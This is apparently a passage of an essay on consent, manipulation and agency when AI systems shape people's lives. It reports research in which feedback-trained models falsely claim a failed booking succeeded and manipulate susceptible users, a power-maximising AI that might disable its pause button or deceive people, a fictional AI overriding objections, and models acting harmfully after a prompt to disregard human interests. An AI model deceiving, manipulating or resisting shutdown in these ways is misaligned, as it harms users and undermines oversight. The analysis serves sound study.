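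People who refused something may still have grounds to object even if they are later glad it happened. Shiffrin considers a patient who was given a harmful operation without her consent, only to provide her with some benefit, and who is glad of it on the whole. Shiffrin thinks this patient can still claim compensation for the harm, while a patient whose surgeon harmed her to prevent something worse cannot.

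Gratitude also comes too late to guide the decision. When the planner moved the 600, it had only a forecast that they would be grateful, so a defence based on gratitude becomes an appeal to hypothetical consent or expected welfare, with the same weaknesses. If actual gratitude made the difference, the planner would have acted permissibly towards those who came to approve and wrongly towards those who didn't, even though it treated them the same way and may have had equally good forecasts for both.

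Gratitude also does not track the moral differences it would have to explain. Enoch points out that his Christian Scientist might be perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards. The doctors would still have gone against a commitment central to her life, but treating the patient who was afraid of needles would not have gone against any such commitment.

People also tend to be glad of the lives they have. After a year with her assigned friends, a woman may not want to give them up, but she would probably have felt the same way about friends she found herself if the planner had left her alone. Her gratitude shows that she values these people, but not that the scheme made her better off than she would otherwise have been, let alone that the planner was entitled to impose it.

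Parents are entitled to make a seven-year-old learn to swim, whether or not the child ever thanks them. The planner had no such authority over the 600. A child's later gratitude is some evidence that the parents used their authority well, but they already had that authority.

The 800 who now approve can still forgive the planner, give up any claim to compensation, and agree to a second year under the scheme. That agreement would cover only what the planner did from then on, and only for the people who gave it. It would also be worth less if the planner had spent the first year shaping what they wanted.

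## When does saying yes fail to count as consent?

Saying yes gives permission only if the person is competent, informed and acting voluntarily. Suppose the operators ask the 800 people who now approve of the scheme to agree to a second year. Some might say yes because the planner controls every home they could move to, and others because it has spent twelve months shaping what they want. Force and threats are fairly easy to recognise, but the methods an AI system might be best at are much harder to tell apart from ordinary persuasion.

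### Force, threats and missing alternatives

Suppose a care-home robot lifts a resident out of bed at seven every morning, whatever she says. If she says "fine" one day, she may mean it, or she may just be resigned. The robot is forcing her if saying no would not have stopped it, and in that case her yes is weak evidence that she gave permission.

Suppose a warehouse's scheduling software cuts the shifts of workers who decline to wear a location tracker. This is a threat, because workers who refuse lose shifts they would have had, and were entitled to, if nobody had proposed the tracker. If the company instead pays $200 a month to anyone who wears one, that is an offer, because a worker who declines keeps her old job and pay. A payment of $2,000 a month would still be an offer, even if hardly anyone could bring themselves to refuse it.

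When nobody has made a threat, having only one bearable option does not by itself invalidate consent. A man with appendicitis has no acceptable alternative to surgery but can still validly agree to it. It matters more who removed the other options, and whether the provider exploits their absence when setting terms. Suppose the only clinic within 200 miles is an AI clinic whose terms let it sell his medical records. If he would refuse those terms were there a second clinic next door, the owner is getting his agreement because he has no other choice. The case against the validity of his consent is stronger if the owner bought the second clinic and closed it.

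### Can a developer's values coerce users?

Companies that build AI assistants decide what the assistants will refuse to do, and most users have no say in it. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether this is coercion. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to buy meat because its built-in values forbid it. If this is coercion, whoever chose the values is coercing the user through the assistant. Steingrüber and Baum accept that coercion can be indirect, since an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting that person's use of their bank account.

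Whether the developer coerces anyone depends on the user's alternatives. If the user can easily buy the meat in person, or switch to an assistant with different values, the developer coerces them no more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. But if law or common practice made that assistant the standard way to shop, the user could get meat only with great difficulty, and the developer's choice might amount to coercion.

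The number of competing companies is a poor guide to whether users are free in this sense. If five assistants all refuse to buy meat, a user is no freer than with one that refuses. Even a single dominant assistant coerces nobody by refusing if users can buy meat from a nearby butcher. That option can disappear without anyone intending it, for example if butchers close because most people have started shopping through assistants.

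Coercion can be justified, as when police stop a drunk driver, so Steingrüber and Baum also ask what could justify coercion by a developer. People disagree deeply about values, and no developer can prove that its own are correct. A developer might use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each ethical theory and choosing the option with the highest weighted score. Or it might let everyone affected decide democratically. But somebody has to set the voting rules, and people could reasonably reject them. The values that everyone accepts may also be too few to guide a system. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor voters are enough alone. They also point out that keeping differently aligned systems available would prevent the coercion, so nobody would need to justify it.

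Being free to leave a system is not the same as having authorised it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes this point about social media, which greatly widened access to audiences and made it easier for people to organise. The article argues that a system can improve outcomes in this way and still be illegitimate if the people subject to it do not regard its rule as rightful.

### Deception and manipulation

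A deceived person says yes to something other than what they think they are agreeing to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the users could not see the failure. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and during training it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Suppose a real user then paid for a hotel. Whether her yes counts as consent depends on whether she would still have paid if she had known the booking had failed.

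Manipulation doesn't require a false statement. After a failed booking, the same model sometimes tried to discourage users from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in that weather. The weather might really have been terrible, but raising it helped the model avoid a bad rating. One test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew why the system was using it. A doctor can tell a patient that she is describing the risks of smoking because she wants him to quit, and her argument is no less persuasive. The remark about the weather would lose most of its effect if users knew it was meant to avoid a bad rating.

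This test misses some cases. People choose a medical treatment more often when they read about its survival rate than when they read about the equivalent death rate. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites this as evidence that people partly construct their preferences as they answer. Knowing about the effect may not remove it, and every question needs some wording. Anyone seeking consent from a large group can at least try both versions. If 70% agree after reading about survival and 50% agree after reading about deaths, at least 20 people in every 100 would change their answer with the wording.

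### Preferences that have adapted to poor options

Someone can agree freely, knowing all the facts, and still be settling for what they have learned to expect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. The fox's taste changes because the grapes are out of reach, and unlike a person who deliberately trains themselves to want less, he neither notices nor controls the change.

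Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and did not protest, because she saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing, and proposes a list of capabilities that everyone should have.

Suppose an isolated man of eighty says that he prefers his AI companion to human company. To find out whether he has only adapted to being alone, somebody could arrange regular visitors, give him time to get used to them, and ask again. If he still prefers the companion, he probably just likes it more. The visitors have to be real, because if he has adapted to being alone, he will also imagine human company as unappealing.

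This argument is easy to abuse. Nearly everyone adapts to what they can get, and a planner that dismissed the stated wishes of anyone with a hard life would end up ignoring the people with the least power. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that we should judge them by what the person thinks of them on reflection. Even if the old man's preference comes only from loneliness, that is no reason to take the companion away, though it is a reason to offer him company.

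### Systems that can change what people want

The tests for deception, manipulation and adaptation all depend on what a person would think if they had more facts, more options or a clearer view of how someone is influencing them. These tests become unreliable if the system can also change what the person would think.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem formally. The standard model of an AI system's task has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. The paper adds the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's state of mind, so the same step can have more than one score.

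In the first example, Bob has two possible states of mind, natural and influenced. At each step, the AI can either show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Bob scores the conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state.

Suppose the AI shows them ten times in a row, and the natural Bob scores doing nothing at 0. The natural Bob would score the whole run at −1,000, while the influenced Bob would score it at +1,000. If Bob scores each step according to his state when it begins, he gives −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800. A system that maximises this running total will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where the change is permanent. If the person's average score after the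 change is higher than any they could reach without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Recommender systems that maximise clicks come close to using this running total, because each click reflects what the user wants by the time they click. Carroll and colleagues compare the running total with seven alternatives and find problems with all of them.

| Scoring rule | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
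|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in old goals, even ones the person now hates |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still reward bad influence |
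| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person, treated as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction when the versions disagree |

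Trusting a person's initial judgement can leave them stuck in a life they dislike, even though it may look safest because the system cannot raise its score by changing that judgement. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves the original Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

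Under the rule of unambiguous improvement, the AI may act only if every version of a person likes the result at least as much as what would have happened without the AI. This resembles a Pareto improvement in economics, with versions of one person in place of separate people. In Bob's case, the rule requires the AI to do nothing. It would also stop the AI planner from enrolling the 400 or more people who went from refusing to approving, assuming they refused because they rated the scheme below their old lives. The rule is strict because any version a person could become has a veto, including one that only manipulation could produce.

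The scores alone can't separate good influence from bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob dreads and then comes to love, every number can stay the same, but the influence seems much less sinister. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other stories, and note that their model can't directly represent what people think about having their minds changed. Letting people score the change itself would bring the model closer to consent. Someone could then accept piano lessons and reject a secretly adjusted news feed, even if either would leave them happier.

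### Training on approval

Williams and colleagues also simulated users seeking something like therapy, some of whom gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful habits, such as drug use. The model was almost harmless at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging these habits. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from cues about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad conversations both helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

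The users were language models prompted to play gullible or independent people, so the experiments show what this incentive can produce, not how often it happens in practice. They do give a reason to distrust high approval rates, because a system could have the sincere and well-founded approval of 98% of its users while manipulating the rest.

Later work tries to identify which changes of mind an AI system should respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes, such as those that come from considering all the relevant information, from ones that a designer might do better to ignore. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as governing how AI changes people's preferences over time. Among other things, they want people to endorse the changes on reflection and be protected from manipulation. These aims are sensible, but a system that is good at shaping preferences might also shape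 people's reflections, so somebody outside the system has to check for this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population, whose values may drift or shift abruptly while AI systems are adapting to them.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such influence in a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

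They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

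A small Claude model first screened out barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild and confirming a delusion was severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion was mild and systematically handing over moral judgement was severe. For actions, the scale ran from asking "should I send this now?" to outsourcing many decisions across different areas of life. The model was also instructed to consider the stakes and whether the user pushed back.

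To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on these scales and four related ones. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. One level can be the difference between moderate and severe, so the rates are only rough. Anthropic gives them in its own summary of the study:

| Potential for distorting | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
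| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it risked severely distorting someone's beliefs. Signs that distortion had happened were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and to have acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. These rates are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never come back to mention it.

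Claude seldom pushed people towards anything. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of the users who relied on Claude most heavily had no effective support from other people. Like the old man with the companion, some of them may have preferred an AI because they had nobody else.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% had a thumbs-up. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher approval rate than this baseline. The rate was below the baseline when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is partly by definition, because the researchers counted regret as a sign of such action. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average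 ratings, so, like the influenced Bob, they approved of what had changed their minds.

These ratings come from users who chose to leave them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the period, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

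Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. To test whether such a model would discourage disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to produce such replies. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. As the batches grew, the share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly rose or fell, whereas it would have fallen if the model discouraged them.

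In one of these conversations, a tired user with a report due and no lunch asks Claude to decide what they should do. One reply orders the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives similar advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. The researchers' grader marked the first as disempowering, but it seems to do little harm, since the user wanted someone else to make a small decision. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best".

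The researchers also caution that the high approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They do not treat deference as disempowering in itself, since adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone else's authority, so a thumbs-up for being told what to do may express real consent. Single transcripts can't show whether a user chose to defer or drifted into it, and the researchers recommend interviews and studies that follow people across many conversations. Outsiders may be able to do some of this work, as three external institutions have run their own studies on Claude usage data in an Anthropic pilot programme.

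### Testing the 800 approvals

The planner's operators know that 800 people approve but not why. They would first need to find out what people thought they would lose by answering no. If the planner ran the survey and could match answers to names, anyone whose home depended on it had a reason to say yes. An outside body would then have to repeat the survey anonymously, and people would have to believe that it was anonymous. If the operators had rewarded the planner for high approval, it had the same incentive as the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, and the answers of its most suggestible residents would be the least reliable.

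A comparison group could show how much of the rise in approval from 400 to 800 the scheme caused. Suppose the operators had described the scheme to 1,000 similar people in another town without running it there, and the number who approved had risen from 400 to 500 over the same year. Living under the scheme would then account for about 300 of the 400 extra approvals in the first town.

That would still not show whether people had discovered that they liked their new lives or whether the planner had manipulated them. To find out, each person would need to see a record of what the planner had done to influence them, and why. A woman will probably still approve if she reads that the planner introduced her to a neighbour because they both sing, but probably not if she reads that it held back her old friends' messages until she stopped missing them.

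Even if a person reads the record, the planner has already had a year to shape her. It could not have influenced what she said before the scheme began. If the operators had asked the 600 refusers at the start what might change their minds, and which ways of changing them they would accept, they could now compare those answers with the record. They asked only for a yes or a no, so they have no such answers from the 400 or more people who went from refusing to approving.

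## Can AI help people without taking their decisions away?

An AI system can leave people with little to decide just by being good enough at helping them, even if it never threatens, deceives or manipulates them. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest as you would have anyway.

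You earned 99.975% of the $1,000,000 yourself. But if you had not been going to work, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the full amount. Nobody forced you to do anything and you are $250 richer, yet your work made no difference to how much you ended up with.

### Why a bigger gift can interfere less

The problem is easier to see if we compare this AI with two others that give everyone a fixed amount.

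| What you would earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if it always gives $250 | Total if it always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Someone who would earn $999,750 gets $250 from either of the first two AIs, so her bank statements would look the same. But the top-up shrinks by a dollar for every extra dollar she earns, until she reaches $1,000,000. The AI that always gives $1,000,000 helps her far more, and she still keeps the full benefit of her work. Yudkowsky concludes that the larger gift interferes less with her life.

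He also considers an AI that gives $1,000,000 because it wants her to finish with exactly $1,999,750. He thinks she has again lost control, although she receives the same amount as before. This seems to make her welfare depend on how the AI reasoned. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that her welfare depends on what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. An auditor could test for that by giving the AI cases with different amounts of work, without understanding its reasoning.

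How much she has lost depends on why she was working. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or an AI cured it. A woman building a business may care a lot whether the success is hers. She might also welcome a guaranteed minimum, as people do when they buy insurance. If she asked for the top-up, she at least chose the arrangement that made her later work matter less, but if she didn't, the AI took that choice from her, and she may never find out.

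Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI could help by improving the rules people live under, then leaving them to make their own plans. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and act accordingly. People also know that gravity treats everyone alike, so they have learned to build aeroplanes that work with it instead of praying to it to spare them. The AI planner could similarly build more homes and publish a simple rule for allocating them, instead of choosing a home for each person.

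However, rules that make life much better may not be simple. Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems already do badly by this standard, because nobody can know all the regulations.

### A better world that nobody chose

In January 2009 Yudkowsky also published *Failed Utopia #4-2*, a short story about an AI that comes close to helping people well. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with his youth restored. The AI tells him that its programmer wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions. Among other things, the programmer made it unwilling to lie, arrange people's lives or tamper with their minds.

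The AI has decided that men and women cannot make each other as happy as partners it designs for them would. It has therefore moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created new partners for everyone. It expects humanity to be much happier starting in about a week.

Stephen, who loves his wife, objects. The AI can already predict his arguments, accepts that he is not really mistaken, and knows that people would have wanted it programmed differently. It continues anyway because its precautions don't require it to stop when someone objects. The programmer knew that people can be wrong about what will make them happy.

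One precaution does respond to refusals, by requiring the AI to die once 90% of humanity has asked it to. The figure has reached 89.8% by the time the AI speaks to Stephen. It dies moments later, but everything it did remains. The rule lets humanity end the AI, but only after people's marriages have already been lost.

The story is also a problem for the idea of helping people through better rules. The AI ended ageing, prevented lethal violence and made food easy to gather. It then disappeared, leaving people to rebuild science and technology themselves. They can learn how their new world works and plan their own lives in it, but they never agreed to live there. Stable rules protect people's later decisions without giving them a say in the rules.

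Some of the story's early readers said they would prefer its world to the present one. They may be right about their own welfare, but that would not give the AI permission to move Stephen.

### The cost of holding back

An AI that refuses to help can also leave people worse off. Suppose it can cure a disease that will otherwise kill 100 of the planner's 1,000 people, and 90 of them want the treatment. If the AI withholds the cure so that people can live by their own strength, those 90 die because of a principle they never accepted. If it treats all 100, it overrides the ten who refuse. If it offers the treatment and lets each person decide, it saves the 90 and respects the choice of the other ten.

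An AI can therefore often help people and still ask them first. Doing both is harder when it cannot help people separately, for example if it can only deliver the cure through the water supply. Then either the ten people who refused the cure get it anyway, or the 90 who wanted it go without.

Laukkonen and colleagues think AI safety research has concentrated too much on preventing harm. A system can follow every rule against harm and still do little to help people live well. They want users to be able to choose between an assistant that only follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development. Someone who wants an AI to nag him about exercise could then choose one that does.

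### Penalising the loss of goals

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that doing what people intend is not a safe enough aim for an AI, because the AI can change what they intend. They want AI to preserve people's agency as well, so that people have valuable goals to choose from in the future and can achieve the ones they choose.

Their formula scores a possible action in four steps:

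1. List the goals open to a person. Give each a value, *f*, based on how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. The sum is her present agency.
2. Predict the value of each goal after the action.
3. If a goal's value has fallen, multiply the new value by a penalty factor, ζ. If it has not fallen, multiply by 1. Add up the results.
4. Repeat this for everyone affected, and add the total to the AI's estimate of how well the action fits its user's intentions. The AI picks the action with the highest combined score.

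For one person, the agency part of the score is *K′* = Σ *U* × *f*(after), where *U* is either 1 or ζ.

Suppose a student could become a nurse, a teacher or a musician, and these goals have values of 5, 4 and 3. Her agency is their sum, 12. An AI tutor proposes a course that would raise nursing to 9 but reduce teaching and music to 2 each. Without a penalty, her agency would appear to rise to 13. If ζ is 0.5, the penalty halves the values of the two reduced goals, so the total is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 and the course reduces her agency.

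But the formula fails when an action destroys a goal. Suppose another course raises nursing to 13 and makes the other two careers impossible, so that each is worth 0. Multiplying 0 by any penalty factor gives 0, so the total is 13 and this course looks better than leaving her alone. Mitelut and colleagues introduced the penalty to keep a large gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of others, but it has no effect in that case. Basing the penalty on the amount lost would fix this. If the AI deducted two points for every point of value lost, the score would be 13 − 2 × (4 + 3) = −1.

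Someone also has to decide which goals count. The formula includes only goals that promote well-being, so an AI that didn't think rock climbing promoted well-being could stop people from climbing without being penalized. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems will increasingly have to make these evaluations because people won't be able to foresee the effects of the systems' actions. The AI would then protect people's options but also decide which ones are worth protecting. To start, they suggest checking actions against agreed standards such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people can at least read and debate.

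### How small nudges add up

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person who chooses repeatedly among four options that pay equally well in the long run. In one version, random outside influences changed how much the person valued each option. After 10,000 choices, the person was still picking all four.

In another version, an AI recommended whichever option it thought the person valued most, and its influence slightly changed those values. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ended up choosing the same option almost every time.

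Nudges in one direction add up because they don't cancel out as random influences mostly do. If each random influence moved a value up or down by one point, 10,000 of them would typically leave it about 100 points from where it began. If the AI instead nudged the value of one option up by 0.005 points 10,000 times, that value would rise by 50 points. The AI would then have more reason to recommend that option again.

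The person received more reward with the AI than without it, so a planner that looked only at reward would count this as a success. The narrowing was milder when the AI knew only the person's original values, and a fixed limit on how far the AI could shift any value largely prevented it.

The simulated person was built to be suggestible, so the result shows how an assistant could narrow someone's choices but gives little evidence of how strongly real assistants do. Someone who always picks the same option, such as the same meal at a restaurant, can also still pick another. The narrowing becomes more serious if restaurants stop serving other meals because everyone's assistant recommends the same one.

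### Measuring how many goals people can reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that aims to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals they might have. The AI does not try to find out what people want or which goals are good for them.

For each possible goal, the AI estimates *V*, the probability that a person would reach it if she tried. The estimate allows for what she knows, the mistakes she might make and how other people are likely to behave. In the simplest version, the AI squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2:

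power = log₂(*V*₁² + *V*₂² + …)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit is equivalent to one more reliable choice between two things.

| What the person can choose between | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1 bit |
| Eight certain outcomes | 8 × 1² = 8 | 3 bits |
| Two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 0 bits |

Squaring makes reliable options count for more than gambles. The person choosing between coin tosses has four possible outcomes but cannot be sure of getting any of them.

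The measure also reflects the problem with the $250 gift. If a woman can choose between three amounts of work, the top-up gives her the same total whichever she picks, so she has 0 bits of power over that total. A fixed gift of either size leaves three possible totals, or about 1.6 bits. Similarly, if a person could choose between eight homes until the planner assigned her one, her power would fall from 3 bits to 0.

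The AI combines people's power by dividing 1 by each person's sum of squares and adding up the results. It tries to keep this total low, now and later. People with few options contribute most to the total, so the AI can lower it most by helping them.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have two options that are certain. The total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI leaves Ann with only one option, her part of the total rises to 1. Even if Ben gains a million options, the total is still slightly above 1, so the trade is never worthwhile. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly for this reason and connect it with minimal individual rights.

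Ann has much less protection when more people benefit. If four neighbours with two options each gain a third option, each neighbour's part of the total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. These gains reduce the total by 0.67, while taking away Ann's choice adds only 0.5, so the AI would take her choice away.

The designers could protect Ann better by raising each person's part of the total to a higher power. In a town of 1,000 where everyone else has at least two certain options, the tenth power would be enough. Taking away Ann's choice would then add 0.999 to the total, while the other 999 people's gains could lower it by at most 0.976. A city of a million would need roughly the twentieth power. Because the designers would have to adjust this protection whenever more people stood to gain from breaking it, it is really a very large penalty rather than a right.

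Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small simulated world where a locked door separated a human from the square it wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go.

They analysed simple cases to work out how else the AI would be likely to behave. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. The best number is about *e*^β − 1, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option that suits her goal. This gives about six options when β is 2 and 19 when it is 3. The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In one case, where people make an error 10% of the time, it asks twice.

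### Power nobody wants, and power over other people

The measure counts an option whether or not anybody wants it. Yet some people in the lottery experiment would have paid to have somebody else choose. People also give up options deliberately, as when a gambler asks a casino to ban him. An AI that maximised power would count the ban as a loss, and might keep asking whether he was sure. It might also push a woman through a training course she had refused, overriding the decision that mattered to her, because the course would qualify her for more jobs and so give her more power.

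People may also want less help from the AI itself. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. It will generally disable only the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. If it believes it is very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. People would then lose their most important decision about the AI, whether to stop it, even though by its own measure it would be keeping them powerful.

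The AI might also mislead people about each other. Villagers may stick to a fishing quota only if they believe their neighbours do, so a false report that everyone is complying could leave them all with more fish. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for this kind of deception, but they are unsure whether it is bad when it increases people's power overall. Villagers who agreed to the quota because of the false report would not have given informed consent.

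Some of the power one person gains is power over somebody else. A man's ability to find a former partner who has moved away counts towards his power, and her ability to stay hidden counts towards hers. Since the AI does not judge their goals, it has to compare what each stands to gain or lose. If he has few other options, the formula gives extra weight to helping him. The AI would also consider social norms, because they affect how people behave and what they can achieve. Norms against stalking might change the result in her favour, but the measure contains no rule that protects her.

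Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics could also cause problems, and their formula contains one. Each person adds to the total that the AI is trying to keep low, so if the AI could influence how many people were born, it would score better with fewer births.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

AI companies write guidance for their assistants on what to do when a person's choice seems bad for that person. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should care about people's long-term well-being and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, the constitution's guidance is that Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy.

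Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant was to point out, briefly and respectfully, when a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's longer-term goals. Once the user understood the concern, the assistant was to respect the user's decision. Both companies' rules resemble the soft paternalism that Feinberg accepted.

Anthropic also says that Claude should encourage people to rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. One person who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while another may want to write it unaided next time. The rule makes sense for both, but Claude has to guess what each would endorse, and it can ask when it isn't sure.

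Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, and requires models to accept being shut down. But being able to stop an assistant is not enough to make sure people keep control of their own decisions, because a model that always stopped when told to could still talk someone out of a career they wanted.

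### How assistants behave in tests

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 AI models supported human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their own future through action. An AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six kinds of behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the tested models' replies by deducting points for specific faults.

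| Behaviour | Average of all 20 models | Scores of particular models or developers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 12.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) 66.9% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 41.6% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 50.2%, Anthropic 23.3% |
| Correcting misinformation | 30.7% | Anthropic 34.8%, xAI 34.3%, OpenAI 34.0%, Meta 25.9%, Google 22.2% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 38.7% | o3 48.8%, GPT-4.1 3.5%, GPT-4.1 Mini 2.1% |
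| Encouraging learning | 30.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) 48.3%, Grok 3 48.3% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 37.2% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Gemini 2 Flash 58.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 21.0% |

The overall average is about 32%. Among the five developers' models, Anthropic's did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. In that test, a user has a harmless but very unusual value, such as a strong preference for palindromic numbers, and has to decide whether to follow it despite some practical disadvantage. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional choice. Anthropic's constitution covers a similar situation, but these models came out before it did.

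The learning test gives the clearest evidence of models ignoring what people asked for. The users, mostly students, asked for guidance without the answer. The typical reply explained every step and then gave the answer anyway.

It is less obvious how a model should reply when a user asks it to make an important decision. A user wondering whether to quit a job might say that they will do whatever the model recommends, and give a reason for wanting it to decide, such as stress. Sturgeon and colleagues count it as a fault if the model decides, because the decision is serious and the model knows little about the person. Those are good reasons for the model to be cautious and explain its doubts. But if the user really wants someone else to choose, an assistant that refuses is overriding their wishes for their own good, so the most paternalistic assistant could get the highest score on this test.

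People also disagree about which replies support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade 900 replies. Agreement between o3's grades and the average human grade was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average person's agreement with the other people was only 0.32. The model is a reasonable guide to the average opinion, but many users would grade the same reply differently.

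Small changes in instructions can also matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked fewer clarifying questions after almost any addition to the user's message, including a word limit. In late 2025 the organisation Building Humane Technology tested whether 15 models put users' well-being first. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that the models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but that 67% began taking harmful actions after a simple prompt to disregard human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept supporting users. Companies that deploy assistants often write instructions that users never see, so users may have less protection than they think.

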